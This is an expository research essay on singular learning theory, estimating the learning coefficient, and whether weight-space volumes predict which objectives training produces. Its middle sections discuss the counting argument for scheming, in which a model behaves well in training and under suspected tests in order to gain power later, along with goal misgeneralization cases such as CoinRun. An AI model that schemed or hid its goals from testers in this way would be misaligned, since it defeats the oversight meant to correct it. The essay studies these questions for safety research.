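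F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

The posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the volume term only in proportion to log n, so a region with slightly higher loss but smaller λ can dominate when n is small and stop dominating as n grows.

Suppose region A has a loss 0.001 higher than region B but a λ that is lower by 10. A has the higher posterior probability as long as 0.001n is less than 10 ln n, which holds up to about n = 117,000.

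| Examples n | A's disadvantage from loss, 0.001n | A's advantage from volume, 10 ln n | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92.1 | about 10^36 to 1 for A |
| 50,000 | 50 | 108.2 | about 10^25 to 1 for A |
| 117,000 | 117 | 116.7 | nearly even |
| 200,000 | 200 | 122.1 | about 10^34 to 1 for B |

The switch is sharp. Between 50,000 and 200,000 examples, the odds change by nearly 60 orders of magnitude.

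The formula leaves out the constant c and other slowly varying terms. If B's constant were larger by a factor of e^20, the switch would come at about 95,000 examples instead. In networks with millions of weights, the constants could differ by much more, and in that case λ and the loss alone would not be enough to predict when the switch happens.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the same trade-off to reason about training, but note that SGD doesn't necessarily find the weights the posterior favours. Their evidence that SGD sometimes behaves like the posterior comes from transformers trained to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. These networks first approached a solution that works for new rules, then moved to one that relies on the particular rules in the training data and has a higher estimated λ. The free energy predicts this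 order if training steps play the role of additional examples, but that substitution is an analogy that no theorem supports for SGD.

### Estimating λ

Researchers estimate λ by letting the weights wander near a trained network w* and measuring how much the loss rises. Each step combines a small move downhill on a random batch, some random noise, and a pull back towards w*. The method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). If it works as intended, it draws weights with probability proportional to

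exp(−t L(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²),

where γ sets the strength of the pull and a larger t keeps the loss lower. If volume grows as ε^λ, the density of weights at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Multiplying it by exp(−tε) gives a distribution with mean λ/t. The estimate of λ is therefore t times the average rise in loss. At t = 30, an average rise of 0.5 gives an estimate of 15.

For the regression transformers, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses eight separate chains of 4,000 steps and discards the first 2,500 steps of each. This took around one hour per training run on a single TPU, Google's AI chip. The step size and t came from trying a grid of values on a few networks.

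*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a large t keeps the samples close to the solution and reduces the systematic error, but the weights then move so little that the results become noisy. If t is too small, the weights may move into a different region. One remedy is to estimate λ at several values of t and extrapolate.

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) checked the method on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, for which the exact λ is available. Every sampler they tried was accurate on average at some step size, but on networks with about 10 million weights, many runs of plain SGLD diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. A version of SGLD that adjusts the step size for each weight, as the RMSProp optimizer does, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked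 networks in the right order.

The adjusted version also fails more visibly. When its step size is too large, it returns absurdly high values or none at all, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values on part of a small language model. No theorem guarantees that either version converges. The existing proofs assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this assumption is false for linear networks with two or more layers.

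Estimates of λ made during training can also be negative, because the network is not yet at a minimum and the weights can drift to a lower loss than the starting point. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) instead uses the variance of the loss, which equals λ/t² in the distribution above. Multiplying the variance by t² therefore gives λ without a reference loss.

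But the loss also varies because each measurement uses a different batch of data. In small networks trained on MNIST, this noise made up 77.5% of the measured variance after 40 passes through the data. When Cai subtracted it, the estimate fell and then rose again in all five training runs, while the uncorrected variance kept falling from pass 40 to pass 100. The corrected values still depend on how strongly the sampler pulls the weights back, so Cai treats them as describing the region at a chosen scale, and as values of λ only under stricter conditions.

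*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) reports the same practical difficulty for a related measurement that uses this kind of sampling. The step size, the pull and t have to be tuned together, and the paper doesn't systematically test how much the results depend on them. In one experiment, the measurements correctly predicted which training data would speed up learning. In another, they tracked how a network learned to handle collisions, a change that can also be measured independently. So the measurements evidently capture something real, although the paper covers only two simulated physical systems.

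Ray-based volume estimates also disagree with SGLD estimates. Scherlis and Belrose found that volume shrinks as ε^(N/2) in Pythia, as it would around a minimum where the loss is quadratic in every direction, whereas SGLD estimates of λ are usually well below N/2. They suspect that their use of KL divergence or of a Gaussian prior explains the difference. The ray method could also be responsible. If half the weights had no effect, a random direction would still change the other half, so r would shrink as ε^(1/2). The volume estimate, which scales as r^N, would then shrink as ε^(N/2), while the true volume would shrink as ε^(N/4).

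A consistent error in λ may not matter much when comparing stages of one training run, but predicting which of two solutions the posterior prefers takes far more precision. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that researchers often depart from the theory's standard temperature because the sampler behaves better at others. With 117,000 examples, the standard choice of t = n/ln n would be about 10,000. An estimate at t = 30 describes how volume grows at excess losses around 300 times larger, where the exponent may be different. If λ is about 1,000 in both regions of the worked example, a 1% error in either value is as large as the difference between A and B.

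## Could volumes show which objectives training produces?

Two networks can do equally well on every available test and still follow different rules, if the rules disagree only in situations the tests leave out. In AI safety, the most discussed case is scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. Some researchers argue that scheming is likely because so many different goals would lead to it. The dispute over that argument has become a question about volumes in weight space.

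### The counting argument for scheming

Joe Carlsmith set out the argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He compares models with different goals that would all earn high reward in training, for instance in a game that rewards collecting gold coins. A model's goal might be fairly specific, such as getting gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer's long-term goal can be almost anything, as long as earning reward now helps achieve it, for example by preventing training from changing that goal. More goals are therefore compatible with scheming than with the alternatives, so on the strict version of the argument, SGD will probably produce a schemer.

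Carlsmith doubts the strict counting argument, because SGD may favour one whole class of models over another. Similarly, the fact that a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one is a poor guide to where Bob ate if he might prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still earn high reward, so he thinks people should take the possibility seriously unless they have a specific reason to think training avoids it. He also notes that the space of possible goals seems infinite, so it needs a measure and not just a count.

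Even if scheming goals vastly outnumber other goals, that might not matter much. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can halve the number of goals that remain possible. Then 100 steps of selection against scheming would cancel the advantage, and large training runs have far more steps than that. But a schemer that behaves perfectly in training fits every example, so the examples alone never eliminate it. Training would select against it only if its loss were slightly higher than that of models with other goals, perhaps because planning its deception takes up capacity. By the free-energy trade-off, a loss 0.001 higher per example cancels a volume advantage of 2^100 after about 69,000 examples.

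### The same reasoning predicts overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply the same reasoning to ordinary learning. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on new inputs. More functions overfit than generalize, so by this reasoning SGD should produce networks that overfit.

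Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function picked at random from all those that fit the 992 problems would get about one new problem in 19,999 right. Its chance of getting more than half of the new problems right is around one in 10^185,000,000. Yet the trained network did generalize. Some networks fit their training data and fail on everything else, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

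Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If all orientations of a die in space were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on a corner. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online post, makes the point with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. This chance has no definite value until one specifies how to draw the chord. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

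Belrose and Pope also object to counting goals at all. Counting them seems to assume that a network stores its goal in a separate component, which training could fill with any of a vast number of goals. They think such a component is unlikely, because networks trained as a whole for one task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts. Even an explicit internal objective might not describe what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching through more plans would produce ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than cunning schemes to avoid lawsuits. On their view, a goal is a summary of a system's behaviour. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously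 at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith replied that a failed prediction about overfitting is weak evidence about scheming. If Bob goes golfing in a town with many more cinemas than golf courses, we learn little about which restaurants he likes. An account of which solutions SGD prefers, and why schemers are not among them, would be stronger evidence.

### Counting over weights

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made a similar counting argument in 2022, replied that Belrose and Pope's parody wrongly counts each function once, however many ways there are to implement it. In his example, only one straight line passes through a set of points, but a huge number of programs draw it, because one can add comments or useless code to any of them.

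Suppose a program is a file of 1,000 bits. If the rule behind the data takes 100 bits to write down, the other 900 bits can be anything, so 2^900 files implement the rule. If memorizing the training data takes 600 bits, only 400 bits remain, and these also have to cover every possible behaviour on new inputs. At most 2^400 files memorize the data, so at least 2^500 times as many implement the rule. Unused weights in a network can likewise take any value, which is one reason why simple functions had so much more volume than complicated ones in Valle Pérez and colleagues' experiments. Counting over weights therefore doesn't predict overfitting, and the parody no longer refutes counting arguments in general.

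But the change doesn't make the argument for scheming work either. Later in his report, Carlsmith estimates how many weights a goal takes up. A capable model already has to represent concepts such as honesty or reward to understand the world, so the goal only has to point to one of them. Pointing to one of 2^50 concepts takes 50 bits, which at one weight per bit is 50 weights out of perhaps a trillion.

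If only one pointer gives the intended goal and all the others lead to scheming, schemers have about 10^15 times the volume. But if scheming also needs 60 bits of extra machinery, for instance to work out when to pretend, the intended goal has about 1,000 times the volume. Carlsmith finds it plausible that scheming needs some extra machinery, but nobody knows how much, and a difference of a few dozen bits changes which has the larger volume.

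Carlsmith points out an odd prediction of the simplicity argument for scheming. If SGD selects strongly for simple goals, and the path it takes doesn't matter, a schemer should have the simplest possible long-term goal. That goal might be maximizing hydrogen, even if the training was entirely about gold coins. He is sceptical of this, partly because he doubts that the path is irrelevant.

Hubinger said he would be happy to count over a network's actual parameters, but he doesn't think anyone understands the parameter space well enough. Critics noted that in 2022 he had described one class of well-behaved models as having essentially one member. That can't be true of weight settings, since reordering the neurons alone gives many equivalent settings. Belrose answered that the correct calculation would use the distribution from which training draws its starting weights. She would not call this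 a counting argument, because it doesn't assume that all possibilities are equally likely. She is describing a volume under the initialization prior, so the two sides largely agree on what to measure.

Belrose later worked with Adam Scherlis to estimate such volumes around trained networks. They suggest that fast volume estimates could measure an architecture's built-in biases. EleutherAI, the research group where Belrose worked, uses such estimates in its post *inductive bias* to study networks with random weights.

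A reader made a similar argument in reply to the 2026 post on Bertrand's paradox. Among all possible settings of an enormous transformer's weights at a fixed numerical precision, the reader argued, some would be superintelligent, but only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly to humans. The post's author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse may produce one with legs, yet evolution can produce legs easily. The reader's argument is about the prior, restricted only to capable networks, but the outcome of training depends on the posterior. A group of weight settings that is rare under the prior can still make up most of the posterior if the training data rule out nearly all the others.

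### What an estimate would need

Calculating how common an objective is requires a definition of what it means for a network to follow it. The definition can be purely behavioural. Take two rules, A and B, that prescribe the same output on every training input, and collect a set of conflict inputs on which they prescribe different outputs. For each solution w, let s(w) be the share of conflict inputs on which the network gives A's output. If the network can only give one of the two outputs, the rest follow B. Let V_A be the volume of solutions with s of at least 0.9, and V_B the volume of those with s of at most 0.1. For a typical solution,

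P(follows A) / P(follows B) = V_A / V_B.

The cut-offs are arbitrary, and solutions between them don't consistently follow either rule. For a trained network, one also has to divide how often training ends in each set by that set's volume, then multiply the volume ratio by the ratio of the two results, as in Scherlis and Belrose's formula for two regions.

The architecture, prior, training data and conflict inputs together determine this ratio, so Bertrand's paradox doesn't affect it. Changing any of these can change the ratio, but all four are facts about a particular training setup. The definition also works whether or not the network has a separate component that stores a goal.

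The two rules don't have to fit the data equally well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that with few examples, the free-energy trade-off can favour a simple misaligned solution over a complicated aligned one, even if the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly.

Scheming is hard to define by behaviour. A schemer does what its designers want whenever it suspects a test, so a conflict input reveals it only if it believes nobody is checking. Otherwise, the measurement counts it as following the intended rule. Schemers with different goals also behave alike in training but differently afterwards, so their total volume is a sum over a vast number of rules that nobody has listed.

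The method is better suited to goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal. In the best-known example, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran to the right-hand end anyway. "Collect the coin" and "go right" fit the training levels equally well, and levels with the coin elsewhere are the conflict inputs.

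### A classifier with two cues

A linear classifier is simple enough that we can calculate the share of volume that follows each rule. It has ten inputs, each +1 or −1. The first nine always share the same value, cue A, and the tenth is cue B. In training, the two cues always agree, and the correct output is their common value. All the weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1.

Let a be the sum of the nine weights on cue A and b the weight on cue B. The classifier fits the training data if a + b is positive, which is true for half of the prior volume. When the cues conflict, the classifier follows A if a is greater than b. Since a has variance 9 and b has variance 1, the correlation between a + b and a − b is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. Two Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation ρ are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π. Dividing by the 1/2 that fits the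 data gives

share of solutions that follow A = 1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π ≈ 80%.

Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero always follows A. In every training example, all ten inputs equal the correct output, so each update adds the same amount to all ten weights, and the sum a is always nine times b.

If the prior's standard deviation for B's weight is made four times larger, that weight's prior variance becomes 16, the correlation becomes (9 − 16)/(9 + 16) = −0.28, and the share of solutions that follow A drops to 41%. Gradient descent started from zero doesn't use the prior, so it still follows A every time.

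Starting from random weights drawn from the prior brings the prior back in, but how much it matters depends on when training stops:

| How the weights are chosen | Share following A, equal priors | Share following A, wider prior on B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the posterior | 80% | 41% |
| Gradient descent from zero | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient descent from a prior draw, stopped as soon as it fits | 65% | 59% |
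| Gradient descent from a prior draw, logistic loss, never stopped | 100% | 100% |

With equal priors, half of the random starting points already fit the data, and 80% of those follow A. The rest move until a + b reaches zero, where a is equally likely to be above or below b, so half of them follow A. In total, 65% follow A. If training on the logistic loss never stops, all the weights keep growing by equal amounts, so the starting point eventually stops mattering.

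Another way to make B's weight matter more is to keep all the prior variances at 1 and multiply the input that carries cue B by four. Every function then has the same volume as it did with the wider prior, so 41% of the solutions still follow A. But gradient descent from zero now follows B every time, the opposite of its result with the wider prior. The larger input makes B's weight grow four times as fast as each of the other weights, and it multiplies that weight's effect by four. B's contribution to the output therefore grows 16 times as fast as that of a single input for cue A, and cue A has only nine inputs. Because the volumes are identical in the two versions, no volume calculation could predict both outcomes without further information about how the network computes its function and how training moves the weights.

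### The precision problem

The difference in entropy between rival objectives can be tiny compared with the total entropy of a large network. In a larger version of the classifier, where 900,000 inputs carry cue A and 100,000 carry cue B, with equal priors, the correlation is still 0.8, so A still has about four times as much volume as B. That ratio corresponds to an entropy difference of 1.36 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for the whole network, or about 0.0000014 nats per weight.

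A method that gets this difference wrong by 0.001 nats per weight is off by 1,000 nats over a million weights. Its estimate of the ratio is then off by a factor of e^1000, or about 10^434, so it would not help decide which rule has more volume. Even an exact formula for the entropy per weight in an infinitely large network would give the same value for both rules, because a total difference of 1.36 nats divided by the number of weights goes to zero as the network grows.

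Estimating the ratio of two volumes to within a factor of ten requires the following accuracy in the difference between their entropies per weight:

| Network | Weights | Largest acceptable error (nats per weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, MNIST | 362 | 0.006 |
| Pakman and colleagues, base model | 75,958 | 0.00003 |
| Example with a million weights | 1 million | 0.0000023 |
| Example with a trillion weights | 1 trillion | 2.3 × 10^−12 |

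Carlsmith's 50 bits equal about 35 nats, or 3.5 × 10^−11 nats per weight in a model with a trillion weights. Local volume estimates are far less accurate than this. Their errors also may not cancel in a comparison of two networks, because the regions around the networks can have different shapes.

Large differences are much easier to detect. If the solutions that follow A have 0.01 nats more entropy per weight than those that follow B, an estimate with an error of 0.001 still identifies the more common rule. With a million weights, A's share of the posterior is so close to 100% that the exact ratio no longer matters. An approximate theory can therefore predict which objective dominates the posterior when the difference in entropy is large, but a small change in the prior or the data could reverse a smaller difference.

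Measuring the ratio directly avoids subtracting two huge numbers. If random draws from the posterior include solutions of both kinds, counting them gives the ratio. If one kind is too rare to count this way, the Wang-Landau algorithm can still measure the ratio.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

Pakman and colleagues measured the volume of each combination of training and test accuracy. The same algorithm would work if test accuracy were replaced by s, the share of conflict inputs on which the network follows rule A. It only needs to compute s after each change to the weights.

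A suitable task would be to distinguish images of the digits 0 and 7, with a bright bar added on the left of every 0 and on the right of every 7. The network could learn the shape of the digit or the position of the bar. Conflict images have the bar on the wrong side. The calculation would show how the volume of solutions varies with s, from 0 (always follows the bar) to 1 (always follows the shape). Two separate peaks near the ends would mean that typical solutions follow one rule or the other, and the volumes under the peaks would give the odds of each. A single peak in the middle would mean that most solutions use both cues and that the image determines which cue they follow.

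Researchers could then train the same network several hundred times and compare the distribution of s with the curve. They could repeat the comparison with different priors, or with a few conflict images in the training set, to see whether training results change when the volumes do. Given the two-cue classifier, it seems worth including at least one pair of setups with the same volumes but different input scaling.

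The calculation should take about as much computing time as Pakman and colleagues' runs, which took weeks on several GPUs. The random walks would have to cover the whole range of s instead of a ten-point window of test accuracy. But each step would evaluate only about an eighth as many images, because 1,000 conflict images would be enough, in addition to the 300 training images.

For very small training sets, even drawing networks at random and keeping those that fit the data would be enough to estimate the volumes. Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 random networks that classified 16 digit images correctly. If a bar were added to the training images, a sample of that size would show what share of solutions classify mostly by the digit's shape, to within about a percentage point.

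No published study appears to have measured a density of states this way. The existing studies use training error, training loss, test accuracy or test loss. Zhang and colleagues' work on grokking comes closest, because the memorizing and generalizing networks both fit the training questions but differ on the others. Test accuracy therefore measures how often a network follows the arithmetic rule. But memorization, unlike "go right" in CoinRun, doesn't prescribe a particular wrong answer to each new question, so their entropy maps reveal little about which of two simple rules would have more volume.

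The same gap appears in *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute. It notes that training runs with the same architecture can end at different kinds of solutions, asks which measurable quantities distinguish them, and suggests tracking training loss and the local learning coefficient. It also asks how much a network's behaviour on new kinds of input depends on its random starting weights, a question researchers can study without calculating volumes.

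### Training many times and counting

The direct way to measure how often training produces an objective is to train many networks and test each one on conflict inputs. This requires neither a prior nor the assumption that SGD samples solutions by volume.

In an early example from 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. The researchers also tested whether the copies could recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model that relies on shared words gets such cases wrong. Accuracy on these cases ranged from 0% to 66%.

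Since all 100 copies began with the same pretrained weights, the experiment measured only the variation that the last stage of training adds. Most studies of today's largest models would have the same limitation, because repeating only the last stage takes far less compute than training the whole model again.

Counting also requires evidence that a network is following the other rule and not just failing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks this in a game where an agent earns reward by opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce and chests plentiful, but it wastes time when keys are plentiful. The study scores the trained agents on both the true reward and how well they collect keys, although it never trains them to collect keys. On levels where the two goals conflict, agents that earned little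 of the true reward generally still collected keys well, so they were competent at the wrong goal. The exception was agents trained only on levels where the goals conflict.

The published scores are averages over several runs, so they can't show how common an objective is. A middling score could mean that half the runs pursue keys and half pursue chests, or that every run does a bit of both. Measuring prevalence requires each run's individual result.

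The CoinRun agents also became a test case in the dispute over counting arguments. According to a later comment on Belrose and Pope's post, placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem. Such levels rule out "go right", but a huge number of strange rules would still fit all the training levels. Training found the intended rule anyway, which suggests that the strange rules have little volume or that training avoids them for some other reason. Another comment objected that such small networks can't scheme. A network that can scheme will give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so extra training levels would not distinguish schemers from other networks. CoinRun is therefore good evidence about simple rival rules but very weak evidence about scheming.

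The main statistical limit is that rare objectives are hard to find. If none of the networks from 100 training runs follows a rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs with no cases. A density-of-states measurement can detect much rarer behaviour, but it gives the rate among typical solutions, not among trained networks. For a rare and dangerous objective, researchers would want both measurements in small networks to learn how much the two rates differ.

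### When the order of training matters

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the training process itself. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on a single goal object. Copies of each then trained on a second goal, giving 96 more agents and 108 in total.

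Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen, and ran 100 mazes per pair. Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but the choices were largely consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a single score. The scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

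Agents trained on a single goal tended to generalize by shape more than by colour. This is a measured preference between rules that training doesn't distinguish, since "go to red things" and "go to crosses" both fit a red cross. Agents trained on one goal and then another kept their preferences from the first stage, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the goals shared a feature, the preference for it grew stronger, and the agent learned much less about the second goal's other feature. Swapping the order of the goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

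These effects are a problem for volume calculations because a posterior depends on which examples the training data contain but not on their order. If the posterior includes the data from both stages, swapping the stages should make no difference, and if it includes only the second stage's data, the first stage should have no effect. Neither prediction fits the agents that Brown and Young trained. They trained only one agent per sequence of goals, so chance may explain some individual differences, but the same patterns appear across many sequences.

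The two-cue classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose earlier training on cue B alone has left b at 5 and a at 0. The classifier then trains on examples where the cues agree, until a + b reaches 6. Each of the ten weights grows by 0.1, so a ends at 0.9 and b at 5.1, and the classifier follows B. If all the weights start at zero instead, each grows by 0.6, so a ends at 5.4 and b at 0.6, and the classifier follows A. Both cases have the same second-stage examples and the same set of solutions.

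Brown and Young's own method for predicting preferences works in much the same way. It represents an agent with a few numbers for how much it values particular features, and simulates how training would change them. They show that the process resembles a series of projections, in which each stage moves the numbers by the shortest route to values that satisfy its training goal. The method predicted the preferences well, including for kinds of training sequence not used to fit it. Setting its parameters requires measurements from other trained agents, whereas a volume calculation requires only the architecture, the prior and the data. But the method accounts for the order of training, which a calculation based on a single posterior can't do.

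## Where the assumptions fail for large models

Volume calculations ignore the order of training. They also assume random inputs, a fixed way of measuring volume, an optimizer that samples solutions in proportion to their volume, and data that the network can fit exactly. Large language models depart from all of these assumptions. Some of these failures matter much more than others, and several can be at least partly corrected.

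### Structured data

Gardner's formula assumes that the components of every input are independent and random. But a perceptron's output depends on the input only through the weighted sum w · ξ. If many weakly related components contribute to that sum, the central limit theorem makes it nearly Gaussian, whatever their individual distributions. Researchers can therefore try replacing real inputs with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and covariances. When this gives the right answer, it is called Gaussian universality.

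Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, tested formulas derived for Gaussian data on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and grayscale CIFAR-10. They passed the images through a layer of fixed random weights and generated the labels with a random linear teacher. The formulas matched the training and test errors of both regression and classification. With raw CIFAR-10 pixels, the formulas still matched the training error of regression, but clearly not the test error.

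Random teachers are the easy case, because a random direction has little to do with how the images cluster. But the labels people care about usually follow the clusters, as digit classes do. For regression on two round clusters on opposite sides of the origin, Pesce and colleagues derived an exact correction to the result for a single round cloud. The correction grows with the square of the teacher's alignment with the line between the clusters, and its sign depends on the load. If each cluster's centre is one standard deviation from the origin and there is almost no regularization, their formula gives a higher test error than the single-cloud result below a load of about 0.41, a lower one between 0.41 and 1, and the same one above 1.

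*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the average direction of the trained weights. On a new input, a trained linear model's output behaves like the output of the average weights plus Gaussian noise, so it is Gaussian only if the data are Gaussian along that direction. When a classifier separates two clusters, its weights point in the direction along which the data have two humps, so the data are not Gaussian there. A Gaussian substitute for the data can still predict the error correctly for squared loss. In one example with 30 two-humped inputs and 50 training points, it failed when the loss also included some absolute error. It also failed on MNIST, even though its mean and covariances matched the data's. The derivation relies on an unproved extension of a theorem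 about Gaussian data, although simulations support it.

Networks with a layer of random features have a similar problem. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) let the numbers of neurons and examples grow as the square of the input dimension. Barbier and colleagues' theory of wide networks scales the number of examples the same way. If the target depends on only a few directions in the input, the Gaussian substitute fails when either the training loss or the test loss is not squared error. This includes ordinary classification, where the test loss counts mistakes. Their repair treats the few relevant directions exactly and replaces only the rest with Gaussian variables. Another repair uses a mixture of Gaussians, which *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) supports for training, for sampling and for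 images from a generative network.

*Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (Bocchi, Negri and colleagues, 2026) contains the calculation closest to language modelling. The model takes a long sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), each represented by a vector of d numbers. It multiplies each vector by a d × d weight matrix specific to that position, adds the results, and outputs the token whose vector best matches the sum. An approximate replica calculation shows that the best possible learner first learns the directions in which the vocabulary's vectors vary most, even if the teacher treats all directions alike.

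In a simpler version without a vocabulary, each label gives the exact direction of the teacher's output. With d = 1,000, each label supplies 999 equations, so about 1,001 examples per position, or one for every 999 weights, are enough to recover the teacher. A load far below 1 can therefore be ample when the labels are informative enough. But Bocchi and colleagues draw every token independently and uniformly. In real text, each word depends on the words around it, and a language model has to learn that dependence.

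### The choice of measure

A network with one input x, one ReLU neuron and one output computes a · max(bx, 0). If b is positive, all pairs (a, b) with the same product ab compute the same function. The positive pairs with a product between 1 and 1.1 form a strip of infinite area along a hyperbola. The area is 0.46 if both weights have to stay below 10, and 1.38 if they have to stay below 1,000.

In deep networks with enough weights and piecewise-linear neurons such as ReLU, the set of weights with a loss below any given level is connected and stretches to infinity. Nguyen proved this result, which Huang and Deng (2026) cite in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

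A prior makes the volume finite, but it assigns very different densities to equivalent weights. The settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, yet a standard Gaussian prior is about 2 × 10^21 times denser at (1, 1). A function's total volume includes the whole curve of equivalent weights, so these differences along the curve don't matter for it. Making the prior ten times wider for a and ten times narrower for b leaves the distribution of the product ab unchanged, so every function keeps its volume. The local volume around one trained network does change, because it depends on the network's position on the curve.

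Training speed also depends on the position along the curve. For a given error in the output, a small gradient step changes ab in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Training can therefore be about 50 times faster from one starting point than from another that gives the same function.

With more weights per neuron, rescaling changes even ordinary volume. Doubling a neuron's 100 incoming weights and halving its one outgoing weight multiplies a region's volume by 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, 2018) measures the width of a minimum by the determinant of the loss's matrix of second derivatives and argues that this avoids the rescaling problem. That holds if the rescaling preserves volume, as in the two-weight network, but for the neuron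 with 100 inputs, rescaling divides a nonzero determinant by the square of the volume factor.

One repair is to compare the total volumes of functions, as Mingard and colleagues did. Another uses normalization layers, which are common in large models and rescale the signals passing through them. Multiplying all the weights that feed such a layer by the same positive number does not change the output, so their length can be fixed and volume measured as area on a sphere, which is finite. This removes the arbitrary limit on weight size, though a uniform measure on the sphere is still a choice of prior.

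### SGD does not settle into the posterior

SGD is noisy because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. If this noise were Gaussian and equally strong in every direction and at every point in weight space, a long run with a small, constant step size would visit weights with probability proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is the loss. This is a version of the posterior whose temperature T is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) lists these conditions, plus a loss with no flat directions, and notes that neural networks violate them.

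In practice the noise tends to be strongest where the loss is steepest. Take a bowl-shaped minimum that is 100 times more strongly curved in one direction than in another, and let the variance of the noise be 100 times larger in the steep direction as well. The weights then spread in each direction in proportion to the noise variance divided by the curvature:

| Noise (same total) | Variance of the weights, steep direction | Variance of the weights, flat direction | Share of excess loss from steep direction |
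|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in both directions | 0.25 | 25 | 50% |
| 100 times stronger in the steep direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99% |

The average loss is the same in both cases, so measuring it would not distinguish them. But the posterior has the elongated shape of the upper row, and SGD explores the flat direction far less. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) makes the general point that, near a minimum, a single temperature can reproduce the total excess loss but not how it is distributed over directions.

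SGD's noise can vanish along a completely flat direction. In the two-weight network, if the correct product is 1 and the labels contain no errors, every batch has zero gradient once ab = 1. SGD therefore stops at the first point it reaches on this curve, whereas the posterior covers the whole curve. This does not affect predictions of the network's behaviour, because every point on the curve gives the same function. That may partly explain how SGD could choose functions at close to their posterior rates in Mingard and colleagues' experiments without sampling weights from the posterior.

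SGD's noise is strong in steep directions and pushes the weights out of sharp minima, so SGD favours flat regions more than their volume alone would suggest. With uniform noise, the time to escape a minimum grows exponentially with the barrier's height. Huang and Deng report a calculation by Mori and colleagues for squared loss, where the noise weakens as the loss falls. In that calculation, the escape rate depends on the logarithm of the loss at the barrier, and on the step size through a power law. The noise can also keep the weights circulating after the loss has levelled off, whereas at equilibrium the flows in opposite directions would cancel.

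*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) proves that uneven batch noise shifts the long-run distribution of even a sampler designed for the posterior away from that target.

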